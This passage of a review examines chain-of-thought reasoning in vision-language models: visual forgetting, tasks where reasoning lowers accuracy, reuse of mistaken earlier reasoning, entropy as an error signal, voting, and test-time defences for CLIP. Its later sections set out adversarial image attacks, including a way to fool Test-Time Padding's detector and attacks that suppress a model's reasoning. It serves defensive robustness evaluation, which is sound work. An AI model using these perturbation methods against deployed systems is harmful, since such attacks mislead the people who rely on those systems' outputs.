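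The chains R1-OneVision and Vision-R1 produced in this experiment averaged only 201 to 251 tokens on the two vision-heavy benchmarks, or a paragraph or two. In fine-grained classification, accuracy fell with a single sentence of reasoning. The results may differ because many MMStar questions need some working out, so the first steps help, while naming a car mostly requires recognising it.

Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's errors by their main cause. It attributed 55.2% to perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33.1% to faulty logic. They then counted an error as recoverable if stopping the reasoning at some earlier point would have given the right answer, and report that 32.35% were recoverable perception errors. They say in the introduction that most perception errors are recoverable, which is consistent only if the 32.35% is a share of all errors.

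This measure tends to overstate how many errors are recoverable, because a model that answers at many points has many chances to be right by luck, especially in multiple choice. When the chain could be cut at only four points (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), 15.4% of errors were recoverable. A single cut recovered 4.5% of errors at the 20% mark and 8.8% at the 60% mark. A quick answer would therefore not have avoided many of these errors, since the model reached the right answer during its reasoning and then abandoned it. The measure also leaves out cases where stopping early would have turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. The accuracy curve includes both kinds of case, so it is better evidence of a net loss.

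### Visual forgetting

Tian and colleagues attribute the late decline to "visual forgetting", their term for a model relying less and less on the image as its reasoning grows longer. As initial evidence, they measured how much of the model's attention goes to the image. Each time a language model writes a token, it spreads a total attention weight of one over the preceding tokens. They added up the weight on the visual tokens and averaged it over the model's layers. In one MathVerse example, this share fell sharply as Vision-R1 reasoned and eventually became negligible.

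Part of such a fall occurs simply because the generated text adds tokens that share the model's attention. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 576 visual tokens and 50 prompt tokens, the image's share is 92% at the start and 62% after the model has written another 300 tokens, even though the model still treats the image the same way. A fall to almost nothing is much larger than this effect would produce. But a low share late in a chain might also be harmless, because a model that has already copied the relevant numbers out of a diagram no longer needs to attend to it.

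Intervening on the reasoning is more informative than observing it. Tian and colleagues inserted either a smaller copy of the image at four points in the chain (visual replay) or a sentence such as "I have to look back" at similar points (the focus prompt). Both interventions produced an immediate jump in visual attention and raised accuracy.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary reasoning (%) | Focus prompt (%) | Visual replay (%) |
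|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | MathVerse | 48.2 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| VLAA-Thinker | MMStar | 49.7 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker | HallusionBench | 54.7 | 55.2 | 56.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker | Average of ten | 51.7 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Vision-R1 | MathVerse | 52.4 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
| Vision-R1 | MMStar | 61.4 | 61.8 | 62.1 |
| Vision-R1 | HallusionBench | 49.5 | 50.5 | 51.8 |
| Vision-R1 | Average of ten | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.7 |

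If forgetting the image caused the late losses, replay should help more on MMStar and HallusionBench, where those losses were largest, than on MathVerse. Each model fit this prediction on only one of those two benchmarks. VLAA-Thinker gained 3.2 points on MMStar but 1.5 on HallusionBench, about the same as its 1.6 on MathVerse. Vision-R1 gained 2.3 points on HallusionBench but only 0.7 on MMStar, less than its 1.0 on MathVerse. The interventions also interrupt the reasoning and add tokens, either of which might change the answer. Inserting a blank picture or a neutral sentence at the same points would have tested for these effects, but Tian and colleagues report no such control.

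Their training method also tests whether the model still uses the image. Without seeing the question, GPT-5 wrote short true and false statements about each picture, such as that a bus sits on a black flatbed trailer. At random points in the chain, the model had to say whether one of these statements was true. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on these statements declined along the chain until it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is better evidence of forgetting than attention weights because it measures what the model can report about the picture. However, the statements interrupted the model's reasoning without explanation, and it may have handled the interruption badly for reasons unrelated to vision.

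Vision-anchored policy optimization (VAPO) turns these checks into a reward. It adds a perception score to the usual rewards for accuracy and format:

R = R_accuracy + R_format + 0.1 · R_perception

The perception score is the weighted share of statements that the model judges correctly, with later checks given more weight. The model receives the score only when its final answer is right, because without this condition it could earn the reward while barely reasoning. VAPO averaged 55.9% across ten benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the same training without the perception score. Its accuracy rose steadily along the chain, without the late fall.

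Tian and colleagues also tried rewarding visual attention itself. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% with ordinary training to 51.8%. VAPO, which trains the model to check statements against the image, reached 56.0%. A falling share of attention to the image therefore does not, on its own, explain the lost accuracy well.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from correcting errors late in the chain, where visual forgetting should be worst. Giving later checks more weight raised the average from 53.8% to 55.9%, as expected from visual forgetting. But in smaller training runs, placing all the checks in the first 60% of the chain gave 51.8%, compared with 52.4% for placing them all in the last 60% and 49.0% for ordinary training. Most of the gain therefore didn't require any checks in the final 40% of the chain.

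### Which tasks gain from reasoning

The effect of reasoning varies much more between tasks than between points in a chain. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) compared direct answering with CoT on six perception tasks and six reasoning tasks. It tested 14 non-reasoning models, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1. The paper's text gives average changes for half of the tasks.

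| Task | Type | Questions | Average change with CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Perception | 200 | −4.8 |
| Locating a described object | Perception | 300 | −4.6 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | Perception | 200 | −3.3 |
| Science | Reasoning | 200 | +2.9 |
| Comparing several images | Reasoning | 200 | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | Reasoning | 200 | +6.1 |

Jin and colleagues describe the effect of CoT as marginal or negative on the other perception tasks, which include reading text in images and avoiding hallucinated objects. On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, larger models often gained accuracy from CoT, while smaller ones tended to lose it.

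A change of 4.8 points equals about ten questions out of 200, and each model answered each question once, with some randomness in its output. Averaging over 14 models removes much of that randomness, but all 14 answered the same questions, so a different sample might shift all the results together. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

One of the counting examples suggests how reasoning can reduce accuracy. Given a picture of nine objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with CoT listed seven and answered seven. Counting from a list depends on the list being complete, and the model didn't check for missing objects. Listing can help only if the model is better at finding individual objects than at estimating their number without listing them.

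In the multi-image task, models tended to describe each picture and then compare the descriptions. This raised accuracy, whereas CoT lowered it in Liu and colleagues' face-matching task, where the same description fitted every candidate. Many differences between maps or diagrams are easy to put into words. The effect of CoT may therefore depend less on whether a task counts as perception or reasoning than on whether words can capture the visual difference that decides the answer. Jin and colleagues' tasks were not designed to separate these two explanations, and none is strictly an object classification task.

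Jin and colleagues also examined which parts of the reasoning tasks models find hardest. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to break problems into smaller questions, some of which required the picture (such as whether two triangles are similar) and some only text (such as solving the resulting equation). Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions, and their scores on these correlated more closely with their overall results. In logic puzzles, over 80% of CoT errors came from reasoning about visual information, meaning that the model perceived the picture correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jin and colleagues count misperception separately, so these errors differ from the perception errors in Tian and colleagues' study.

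The title of their paper refers to a pattern in how models check their own work. They divided each chain into ten parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered the picture and where it reconsidered its argument. Models reconsidered their argument most in the middle of the chain, and reconsidered the picture less and less as the chain went on. But they also told GPT-4.1 to count plain description of the image as reconsidering it, which weakens the evidence for this decline. Anyone solving a geometry problem would show the same decline, because they would read the diagram first and calculate afterwards.

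When Jin and colleagues hid the crucial part of each image behind a mosaic, the models expressed more doubt about both the picture and their reasoning, but they seldom declined to answer. Evidently, a model can write that an image needs another look without acting on what that look reveals.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Training a VLM to reason does not always weaken its visual perception. Tian and colleagues report scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the three reasoning models that other researchers built from it. Besides the benchmarks above, they used V* for questions about small details in images and RealWorldQA to test spatial understanding.

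| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | R1-OneVision (%) | VLAA-Thinker (%) | Vision-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 40.7 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| MMStar | 54.9 | 54.1 | 49.7 | 61.4 |
| HallusionBench | 50.0 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 49.5 |
| V* | 71.4 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| RealWorldQA | 64.3 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

All three reasoning models beat the original model on V* and RealWorldQA, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, which is evidence against a general rule that reasoning harms perception. On MMStar, one model gained 6.5 points and another lost 5.2, although both started from the same weights. Training data and method seem to matter at least as much as whether the model reasons.

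The gains may come from the training rather than the written reasoning. A trained model might do just as well on V* if it answered directly, as Li and colleagues' larger model did on CVBench.

Jin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across all 12 of their tasks. On average, five open reasoning models improved only slightly on the models they were built from. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, Google's commercial reasoning model, did considerably better than ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash on a range of reasoning tasks, including by 24.7 points on algorithmic problems. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers trained the open models too narrowly on mathematics. That is plausible, but Google has not published enough to check whether Gemini's training was broader.

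### What happens when the earlier reasoning is wrong

Zhu, Su and Liu hypothesized that reasoning lowers accuracy because a model builds on an early mistake instead of returning to the image. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, tested this idea by giving the model a mistaken chain of reasoning. They used 800 pairs of similar images from mathematics and university-level benchmarks. The two images in each pair had the same question but different answers. After the model reasoned about one image, the researchers replaced it with the other, left the old reasoning in the conversation, and prompted the model to reflect and answer again. They included a pair only if the model could answer correctly for each image without seeing the reasoning about the other.

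Their main measure is the visual update rate (VUR):

VUR = answers that match the current image / all eligible pairs

A second measure, the prior-answer rate, is the share of answers that match the old image instead. Another VLM judged the matches. VUR measures only what the model answers, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that the model paid little attention to the image.

Qwen3-VL's thinking versions updated far less often than its non-thinking (Instruct) versions. The last two columns of the table show the results when Fan and colleagues blocked the model's access to its old reasoning.

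| Model | Current answer (%) | Old answer (%) | Current answer, old reasoning blocked (%) | Old answer, old reasoning blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 49.5 | 27.6 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 15.8 | 56.2 | 35.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 59.0 | 19.6 | 74.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 31.8 | 47.2 | 53.8 | 1.6 |

The gap in VUR is 33.7 points for the smaller model and 27.2 for the larger. However, another table in the paper gives the 8-billion-parameter thinking model a VUR of 22.6% and a prior-answer rate of only 7.0% in what appears to be the same test. Both tables show that the model seldom gives the current answer, but only the first shows it usually repeating the old one.

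Fan and colleagues asked the question again and blocked the old reasoning by setting the attention to it from the new question and answer to zero. The method requires no training. It nearly eliminated the old answers and raised VUR in all five models tested, from 35.3% to 53.6% overall. Simply asking the model to look again gave no reliable improvement, which fits with Tian and colleagues' finding that their focus prompt added only 0.6 points on average.

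Even with the old chain blocked, the thinking models remained 29.7 and 20.4 points behind the other versions. On 63% of pairs, the smaller thinking model now gave neither the old answer nor the current one, even though it had solved these images by itself. Something other than the old reasoning must account for most of its disadvantage. One possible cause is reasoning that never reaches an answer, which *You Only Think Once* found in small models. Another is the disturbance from masking part of the conversation.

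The evidence that old reasoning misleads models in general is stronger than the evidence about thinking versions. In 16 VLMs, Fan and colleagues deleted the sentences of the old chain that contained observations and deductions. This raised VUR by an average of 43.8 points compared with deleting the same amount of other text, with gains in every model. Deleting only the final answer had little effect on which answer the models preferred. The models thus return to the same conclusion by reusing the facts they wrote down about the old image, not just by repeating the conclusion itself.

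Swapping the image creates an unusual conflict, because a chain of reasoning normally describes the image that is still in the input. Fan and colleagues therefore also collected mistakes that models had made on unswapped questions and had the models try again. The models corrected fewer of these mistakes when the mistaken reasoning remained in their context.

| Model | Errors corrected with old reasoning in view (%) | Errors corrected without it (%) |
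|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 25.6 | 52.0 |

Each model scored between 18.2 and 26.4 points lower when it could see its old reasoning. This supports the hypothesis about early mistakes, at least across attempts. The thinking versions also corrected fewer errors than the non-thinking versions when neither could see the old reasoning. However, each model was retrying questions it had itself got wrong, and a thinking model's errors may be harder to fix.

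Visual forgetting and the reuse of written evidence both predict that a model will stay wrong when the image contradicts its text, but they suggest different remedies. Showing the image again should be enough if the model has forgotten it, but if the model's own text is competing with the image, that text has to be removed. Fan and colleagues changed the text and saw large changes in the answers, so the influence of written evidence is well established in their setting. It remains an inference that this influence grows as a single chain gets longer and causes the late drop in accuracy that Tian and colleagues measured.

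### Whether confidence still signals errors

Someone using a VLM also wants to know which of its answers to distrust. A common signal is the entropy of the answer, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible tokens and low when it strongly favours one:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Here the sum runs over every possible next token v. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested whether this signal persists when a model reasons before answering, using 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The questions come from the "adversarial" part of the POPE benchmark, in which the absent objects named are plausible ones, such as a fork in a picture of a laid table. The photographs are unaltered, so "adversarial" has a different meaning here than in the rest of the literature on attacks.

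Singal measured how well entropy separated each model's wrong "yes" answers from its right ones. His measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. He also computed AUROC for the average entropy of the reasoning tokens.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | No clear answer (%) | Wrong "yes" answers | AUROC, answer entropy | AUROC, reasoning entropy |
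|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 87.4 | 0 | 51 | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71.0 | 22 | 34 | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 86.4 | 1 | 35 | 0.716 | 0.759 |

Answer entropy predicted errors very well in Qwen's non-thinking version but no better than chance in its thinking version. Singal's explanation is that the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model begins to write it. Once the model has written that there is a fork on the table, it answers "yes" with near certainty, whether or not the fork exists. In terms of the formula in the opening section, answer entropy then reflects only the probability of an answer given one chain, and omits the uncertainty about which chain the model would write.

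GLM-4.1V, a reasoning model from Zhipu AI, kept a useful signal, so reasoning doesn't always cause the loss. Singal describes this result as no collapse. But he had no non-thinking version of GLM to compare it with, and GLM-4.1V's score of 0.716 is well below the 0.899 of Qwen's non-thinking model, so reasoning may still have weakened the signal.

The counts of wrong answers are small, and with 34 of them, chance alone can move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.1 in either direction. The fall from 0.899 to 0.492 is far too large to be due to chance, but GLM's difference between 0.716 and 0.759 could be, so its reasoning entropy may be no better a guide than its answer entropy. The fall also depended on the task, since answer entropy in Qwen's thinking version had an AUROC of 0.662 on HallusionBench.

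The thinking version's accuracy was 16.4 points lower mostly because it gave no clear answer on 22% of the questions, so the gap is not strong evidence that thinking harms a simple perceptual task. It was right on 91.1% of the rest, but this isn't evidence that thinking helped, since the unanswered questions were probably harder than average. When Singal discarded the 20% of answers about which the non-thinking version was least certain, that version scored 94.1% on the remainder, so it was still ahead with a similar share of questions answered.

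The thinking version left 31.4% of questions about absent objects unanswered, compared with 12.8% of those about present objects. Confirming that an object is absent requires searching the whole image, which may prolong the reasoning. The model's chains averaged 60 tokens when it correctly said yes, 74 when it wrongly said yes, and 124 when it reasoned without reaching an answer. Longer chains were associated with wrong and missing answers but did not necessarily cause them.

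Sampling several chains for the same image should reveal the uncertainty about which chain the model will write, which a single chain hides. Singal always took the model's most probable next token, which produces one chain per question, and he says random sampling is the most useful experiment still to run.

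## Voting, extra image views and other ways to spend compute

A model can sample several reasoning chains for the same image and combine their answers, which may give a better answer than any single chain. It can instead use inference-time compute to encode altered copies of the image or to process a longer prompt, such as one that repeats a defensive instruction. Of these methods, only encoding altered copies gives the model new visual tokens, which matters most when the image has been attacked.

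### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency randomly samples several reasoning chains for the same question and returns the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The vote estimates the sum over chains in the opening section's formula, of which a single chain shows only one term. With enough samples, the vote settles on the answer with the highest total probability under the model, whether or not that answer is correct.

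Suppose the model has two options and gives five independent answers, each correct with probability p. The majority is right if at least three of the five are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 this gives 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to about 32%, because it favors the answer the model already tends to give. With 25 samples, the figures become 85% and 15%.

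With many classes, the right answer can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than each wrong one. If the right answer is "goldfinch" and it makes up 40% of a model's answers, it still wins when the rest are scattered over a dozen other birds. An attack that pushes the image towards one wrong bird removes this advantage by concentrating the errors there.

The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every image, which is rarely true. Suppose half the images are clear and the model answers them correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are corrupted and it answers them correctly only 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is again 60%. Voting over five samples raises accuracy on the clear images to 99% and lowers it on the corrupted ones to 16%, so the average falls to about 58%.

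The five samples from a corrupted image differ in the words that random sampling picked, but all five start from the same visual tokens. If a perturbation has made those tokens resemble a siskin's, every chain reasons from siskin evidence, and the fifth vote adds hardly any information about the bird beyond the first. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (Zheng and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of seven VLMs by Tong and colleagues in which voting brought modest gains that vanished once the outputs were correlated.

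### Self-selection and test-time augmentation

In self-selection, the model writes several candidate answers, then receives them together with the question and picks one, which replaces the vote. This works on answers that software cannot easily count, such as captions, and the model can pick a correct answer even when a wrong one is more common. But the model has to be able to recognise the correct answer, and it chooses using the same image that led to its errors.

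Test-time augmentation changes the input. The software makes N altered copies, for instance by rotating, blurring or brightening the image and rewording the question, and the model processes each copy separately. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, combine the copies at every token instead of waiting for complete answers. If copy i gives token v the probability pᵢ(v), the software averages

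p̄(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(v)

and emits the token with the highest average. It adds that token to the text for all N copies and repeats the procedure, so the copies jointly write one answer.

Kaya and colleagues compared this method with four others on SmolVLM2, a 2.2-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 questions from each of nine benchmarks. Each method used eight candidates or copies.

| Method | Average score (%) | Seconds per question |
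|---|---|---|
| One answer (baseline) | 43.8 | 1.43 |
| Self-consistency | 36.4 | 3.73 |
| Self-selection | 42.8 | 4.18 |
| Keeping the candidate the model finds most probable | 41.0 | 3.74 |
| Having the model merge the candidates | 43.9 | 4.46 |
| Test-time augmentation | 47.9 | 2.99 |

None of the four existing methods consistently beat a single answer, while augmentation added 4.1 points. Almost all of self-consistency's average deficit came from AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, where its score fell from 68.5% to 3.1%. That is far below guessing, so the likely cause is the step that extracts or counts answers. On the other eight benchmarks, self-consistency averaged 40.6% and the baseline 40.7%.

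About half of augmentation's gain comes from two benchmarks on which the baseline scored exactly zero. Augmentation raised the score to 11.8% on OCRVQA, which asks about text on book covers, and to 5.8% on GQA, which asks about everyday scenes. The model answers 74% of questions about charts correctly, so it can presumably answer some questions about photographs. The zeros therefore suggest that its answers were in the wrong format.

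Further tests by Kaya and colleagues, with 16 copies, support this reading. Altering only the image gave an average of 43.5%, slightly below the baseline, while altering only the question gave 48.2% and altering both gave 48.3%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from altering the question. These alterations were crude (typing errors, split or missing words, swapped sentences), and the original question followed each altered version. Leaving out the original question raised the GQA score from 5.5% to 31.2% but lowered scores on most other benchmarks.

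This is weak evidence that extra views improve a VLM's visual perception. None of the nine benchmarks tests object classification or contains attacked images. Average performance peaked at 16 copies, when each question took 3.3 times as long as generating a single answer.

### Does agreement between views identify the right answer?

One might still use altered views of the image to choose between candidate answers. An answer based on the picture should stay the same after a crop or a change in brightness, while a guess based on the question's wording has no particular connection to the picture.

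A model can, however, give consistent answers across views and still be wrong. In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's weights in a few small steps for each question so that its answers to equivalent inputs agreed. For Qwen2-VL on pictures redrawn in different styles, consistency rose from 61.7% to 98.3%, but accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 22.6%, so the model mostly learned to repeat the same wrong answer. On reworded questions, which it already answered correctly two thirds of the time, the same procedure raised accuracy by 4.1 points.

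Zheng and Kurban tested directly whether agreement between views helps to select answers. Their method, perturbation-grounded selection, starts with eight chains of thought about the original image. It then makes six altered views, by cropping, masking the background, rotating, rescaling or adjusting the brightness, and collects four short answers without reasoning from each. A candidate answer c receives the score

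g(c) = votes for c among the eight chains + 2 · Σₘ ρₘ(c)

where ρₘ(c) is the share of short answers from view m that match c. The candidate with the highest score wins.

Comparing this method with an ordinary vote over the eight chains would be misleading because the method adds 24 answers in a different format as well as using altered views. Zheng and Kurban therefore built a control that takes a majority vote over the same eight chains plus 24 short answers about the unaltered image. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over three runs.

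| Benchmark | Vote over chains (%) | Selection by consistency (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 54.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| MATH-Vision (mathematics with pictures) | 25.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| ViLP (questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer) | 53.2 | 52.3 | 53.7 |

On TextVQA, the control uses no altered views and still does slightly better than selection by consistency, which appears to add 31.8 points. The method has no statistically significant advantage over the control on any benchmark. On ViLP, it scored 1.4 points lower than the control (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.2 points lower), even though ViLP should suit it best because the image contradicts the obvious guess.

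The gain on TextVQA came from the short answers, which outnumber the chains three to one in the control, so the control is close to repeated direct answering. The number of votes does not explain the gain, since a vote over four chains in a smaller version of the test scored 57.0%, about the same as the 54.4% for eight. For this model, reasoning again lowered accuracy on a perceptual task. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, which required the extracted answer to match an annotator's. The effect also varies between models. LLaVA-OneVision scored 78.8% with the vote over chains and 81.3% with the control.

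Only one result noticeably favors selection by consistency. Using half the samples, LLaVA-OneVision scored 22.9% on MATH-Vision with selection by consistency and 20.7% with the control, a difference of about seven questions. With all the samples, the control scored 0.4 points higher.

The altered views did carry visual information. When Zheng and Kurban replaced them with blank images in an earlier run, accuracy on TextVQA fell from 87.7% to 7.9%. They also measured how much more support an answer received from views that kept the relevant part of the picture than from views that removed it. This difference was large on TextVQA and ViLP, but it barely correlated with whether the method beat the control on a given question. They tested two models of about 7 billion parameters on unattacked images, so we don't know from their results whether altered views help against a perturbation.

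### Test-time defences for CLIP

The evidence on attacked images comes mostly from CLIP used as a classifier on its own. The papers call CLIP a vision-language model, but it writes no text and therefore cannot reason in words. It computes a vector f for the image and a vector g for a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfinch", one phrase per class, and gives class c the probability

p(c) = exp(cos(f, g_c)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, g_j)/τ)

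where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and τ, typically 0.01, controls how sharply the closest class wins. Without a defence, a white-box attack brings CLIP's accuracy close to zero.

An adversarial perturbation is fitted to exact pixel positions. Cropping, resizing or flipping the image shifts the perturbation relative to the encoder's patches, which makes it much less effective in some views. Averaging over views can therefore correct errors that repeated sampling from one set of visual tokens cannot.

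*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) presents its method as the first test-time defence for CLIP. The method adds a second perturbation, chosen to move the image's vector as far as possible from where the attack left it. In *TTP*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy with this defence was only 4.3% to 6.8% under a stronger attack, a 100-step PGD with ε = 4/255. They attribute the failure to the defence's detector, which missed many attacked images.

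Their own defence, Test-Time Padding, also first checks whether an image has been attacked. It encodes the image with and without a plain border. The border barely changes a clean image's vector but considerably changes an attacked image's vector. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is above 0.8, CLIP classifies the image as usual. With a black border, this test correctly identified 98.5% of images as clean or attacked.

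An image that fails the test goes through three further steps:

1. The software makes 64 randomly altered views and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident.
2. It adds a border to these views and adjusts the border's pixel values by one gradient step to make the predictions more confident still.
3. It averages the predictions, giving more weight to views whose vectors are close to that of the padded image and far from that of the attacked image without padding.

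RITA, introduced by Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, gives clean and attacked images the same treatment. It makes 64 views of each image and describes each class with four adjustable prompts instead of one. It then compares the whole set of view vectors with the class's set of text vectors by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set to the other:

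cost(class) = min_T Σₙₘ Tₙₘ · (1 − cos(xₙ, zₘ)) − λh(T)

Here xₙ is the vector of view n, zₘ is the vector of prompt m, and Tₙₘ is the share of the matching assigned to that pair. All views have equal weight, as do all prompts, and the last term favours spreading the matches out. RITA predicts the class with the lowest cost. It also keeps a cache of confident views from earlier test images and adds a second cost for matching against that cache.

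Both studies averaged their results over the same eight datasets, which include the aircraft, flowers, cars and pets from the fine-grained experiments. Both also tested a simple alternative, averaging the predictions over all the views. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then adversarial accuracy at ε = 4/255. In the model names, the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the squares the model divides the image into, and L marks a larger model than B.

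| Defence studied | CLIP model | No defence (%) | Plain averaging (%) | Full defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-Time Padding | B/32 | 57.4 / 0.0 | 50.1 / 34.3 | 57.1 / 39.7 |
| Test-Time Padding | B/16 | 61.4 / 0.0 | 58.4 / 31.8 | 61.2 / 42.9 |
| Test-Time Padding | L/14 | 69.1 / 0.0 | 66.6 / 42.5 | 68.9 / 51.6 |
| RITA | B/32 | 53.6 / 0.3 | 57.8 / 32.0 | 58.6 / 32.9 |
| RITA | B/16 | 53.2 / 0.1 | 61.1 / 33.8 | 62.0 / 35.0 |

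Most of the recovered accuracy comes from averaging over views. RITA's other components add about one point. Test-Time Padding adds between 5 and 11 points, and it also avoids the loss of clean accuracy that averaging caused in the same study, because its detector leaves clean images unchanged. We can't tell from the table which defence is better, because the studies report different accuracies even for undefended CLIP on clean images, and RITA was tested against a PGD attack of 7 steps instead of 100.

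At the smaller budget of 1/255, plain averaging kept 48.3% accuracy on the B/32 model and RITA kept 49.7%. Test-time prompt tuning, an older method, kept only 37.8%. It selects the views on which CLIP is most confident and adjusts the prompt to increase that confidence. Zhu, Wu and colleagues argue that confidence is unreliable under attack because a successful perturbation makes the model confident in wrong answers.

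It is unclear how much RITA's cache contributes. The full method keeps 49.7% accuracy on the B/32 model at this budget in one table, but 55.0% in another that tests the components separately. Without the cache it keeps 49.4%, so the cache adds either 0.3 or 5.6 points. The paper also states that every method predicts each image without access to other test images, which is inconsistent with using a cache filled from earlier test images.

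### Did the attacker know about the defence?

The main attacks on RITA were computed against undefended CLIP. They are white-box attacks on the encoder, but they don't account for the extra image views, so they resemble transfer attacks on the full system. An attacker who knew about the views could average the gradient over many random crops and flips and look for a perturbation that works in most of them.

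Zhu, Wu and colleagues report one attack that takes the altered views into account. With the B/16 model and ε = 1/255, RITA kept 53.4% accuracy against this attack, compared with 52.7% against ordinary PGD. An attacker who knows about the views should do at least as much damage as one who doesn't, because they can always ignore that knowledge. The higher accuracy therefore suggests that the informed attack was poorly optimized, so it is weak evidence of how RITA would fare against a good one.

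Li, Pang and colleagues also tried three attacks other than PGD but report none designed to defeat the padding. An attacker could target their detector by adding a term to the loss that keeps the vectors of the padded and unpadded image similar. If the similarity stayed above 0.8, the defence would pass the image to ordinary CLIP, which misclassified almost all the PGD-attacked images in their tests. Meeting both aims within the same budget may be harder than fooling CLIP alone, but the reported accuracies don't measure how much harder.

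Earlier defences of this kind did badly against attacks designed for them. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) selected a representative range of image-classifier defences that optimize something at test time, and tailored an attack to each. None was significantly better than a fixed defence, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect. Test-Time Padding and RITA came later and may hold up better, but until someone attacks them as thoroughly, their adversarial accuracies are best read as upper limits. The same is true of adversarial accuracies for models that use written reasoning, when the attacker has not taken that reasoning into account.

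## Attacks by an adversary who knows that the model reasons

An attacker can target a reasoning model's answer, the reasoning behind it, or whether the model reasons at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of all three on VLMs in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*. They found that CoT gave a good deal of protection against an attack on the answer alone, but much less against an attack that also stopped the reasoning. On simple image classification, it gave almost no protection against any of the attacks.

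MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 all date from 2023, and none is a reasoning model. LLaVA needed extra fine-tuning before it could write out its reasoning. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models, but an adversary has the same three targets in any VLM that reasons in words.

### Why the attacker has to know about the defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines the term this way and treats attempting such an attack as a necessary part of proposing any defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) derive this requirement from Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its whole design. The defender may keep a small secret,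 such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. The random choices that a VLM makes while writing a reasoning chain meet these conditions, but the fact that it reasons before it answers does not. Even without knowing those choices, an attacker can look for a perturbation that works against most of the chains the model might write.

A familiar attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. PGD needs a useful gradient, and some defences spoil the gradient but leave the model just as vulnerable to perturbations that another method could find. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking, and they consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. Attempting an adaptive attack isn't always enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen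 published defences whose developers had tried to attack them adaptively, and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

Written reasoning makes gradient-based attacks harder. The image affects both the reasoning chain the model writes and the answer it gives after that chain, but an ordinary gradient does not pass through the model's word choices. An attack that holds the chain fixed while computing the gradient therefore ignores the image's effect on the chain. If such an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have missed the more important of these two effects.

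### Three attacks on models that reason

Wang and colleagues used white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and up to 200 steps of PGD. The attacker could alter the image but not the question text, and succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer. The multiple-choice questions came from A-OKVQA, which tests common-sense judgements about photographs, and ScienceQA, which covers school science. The CoT prompt asked for a rationale of at least three sentences before the answer.

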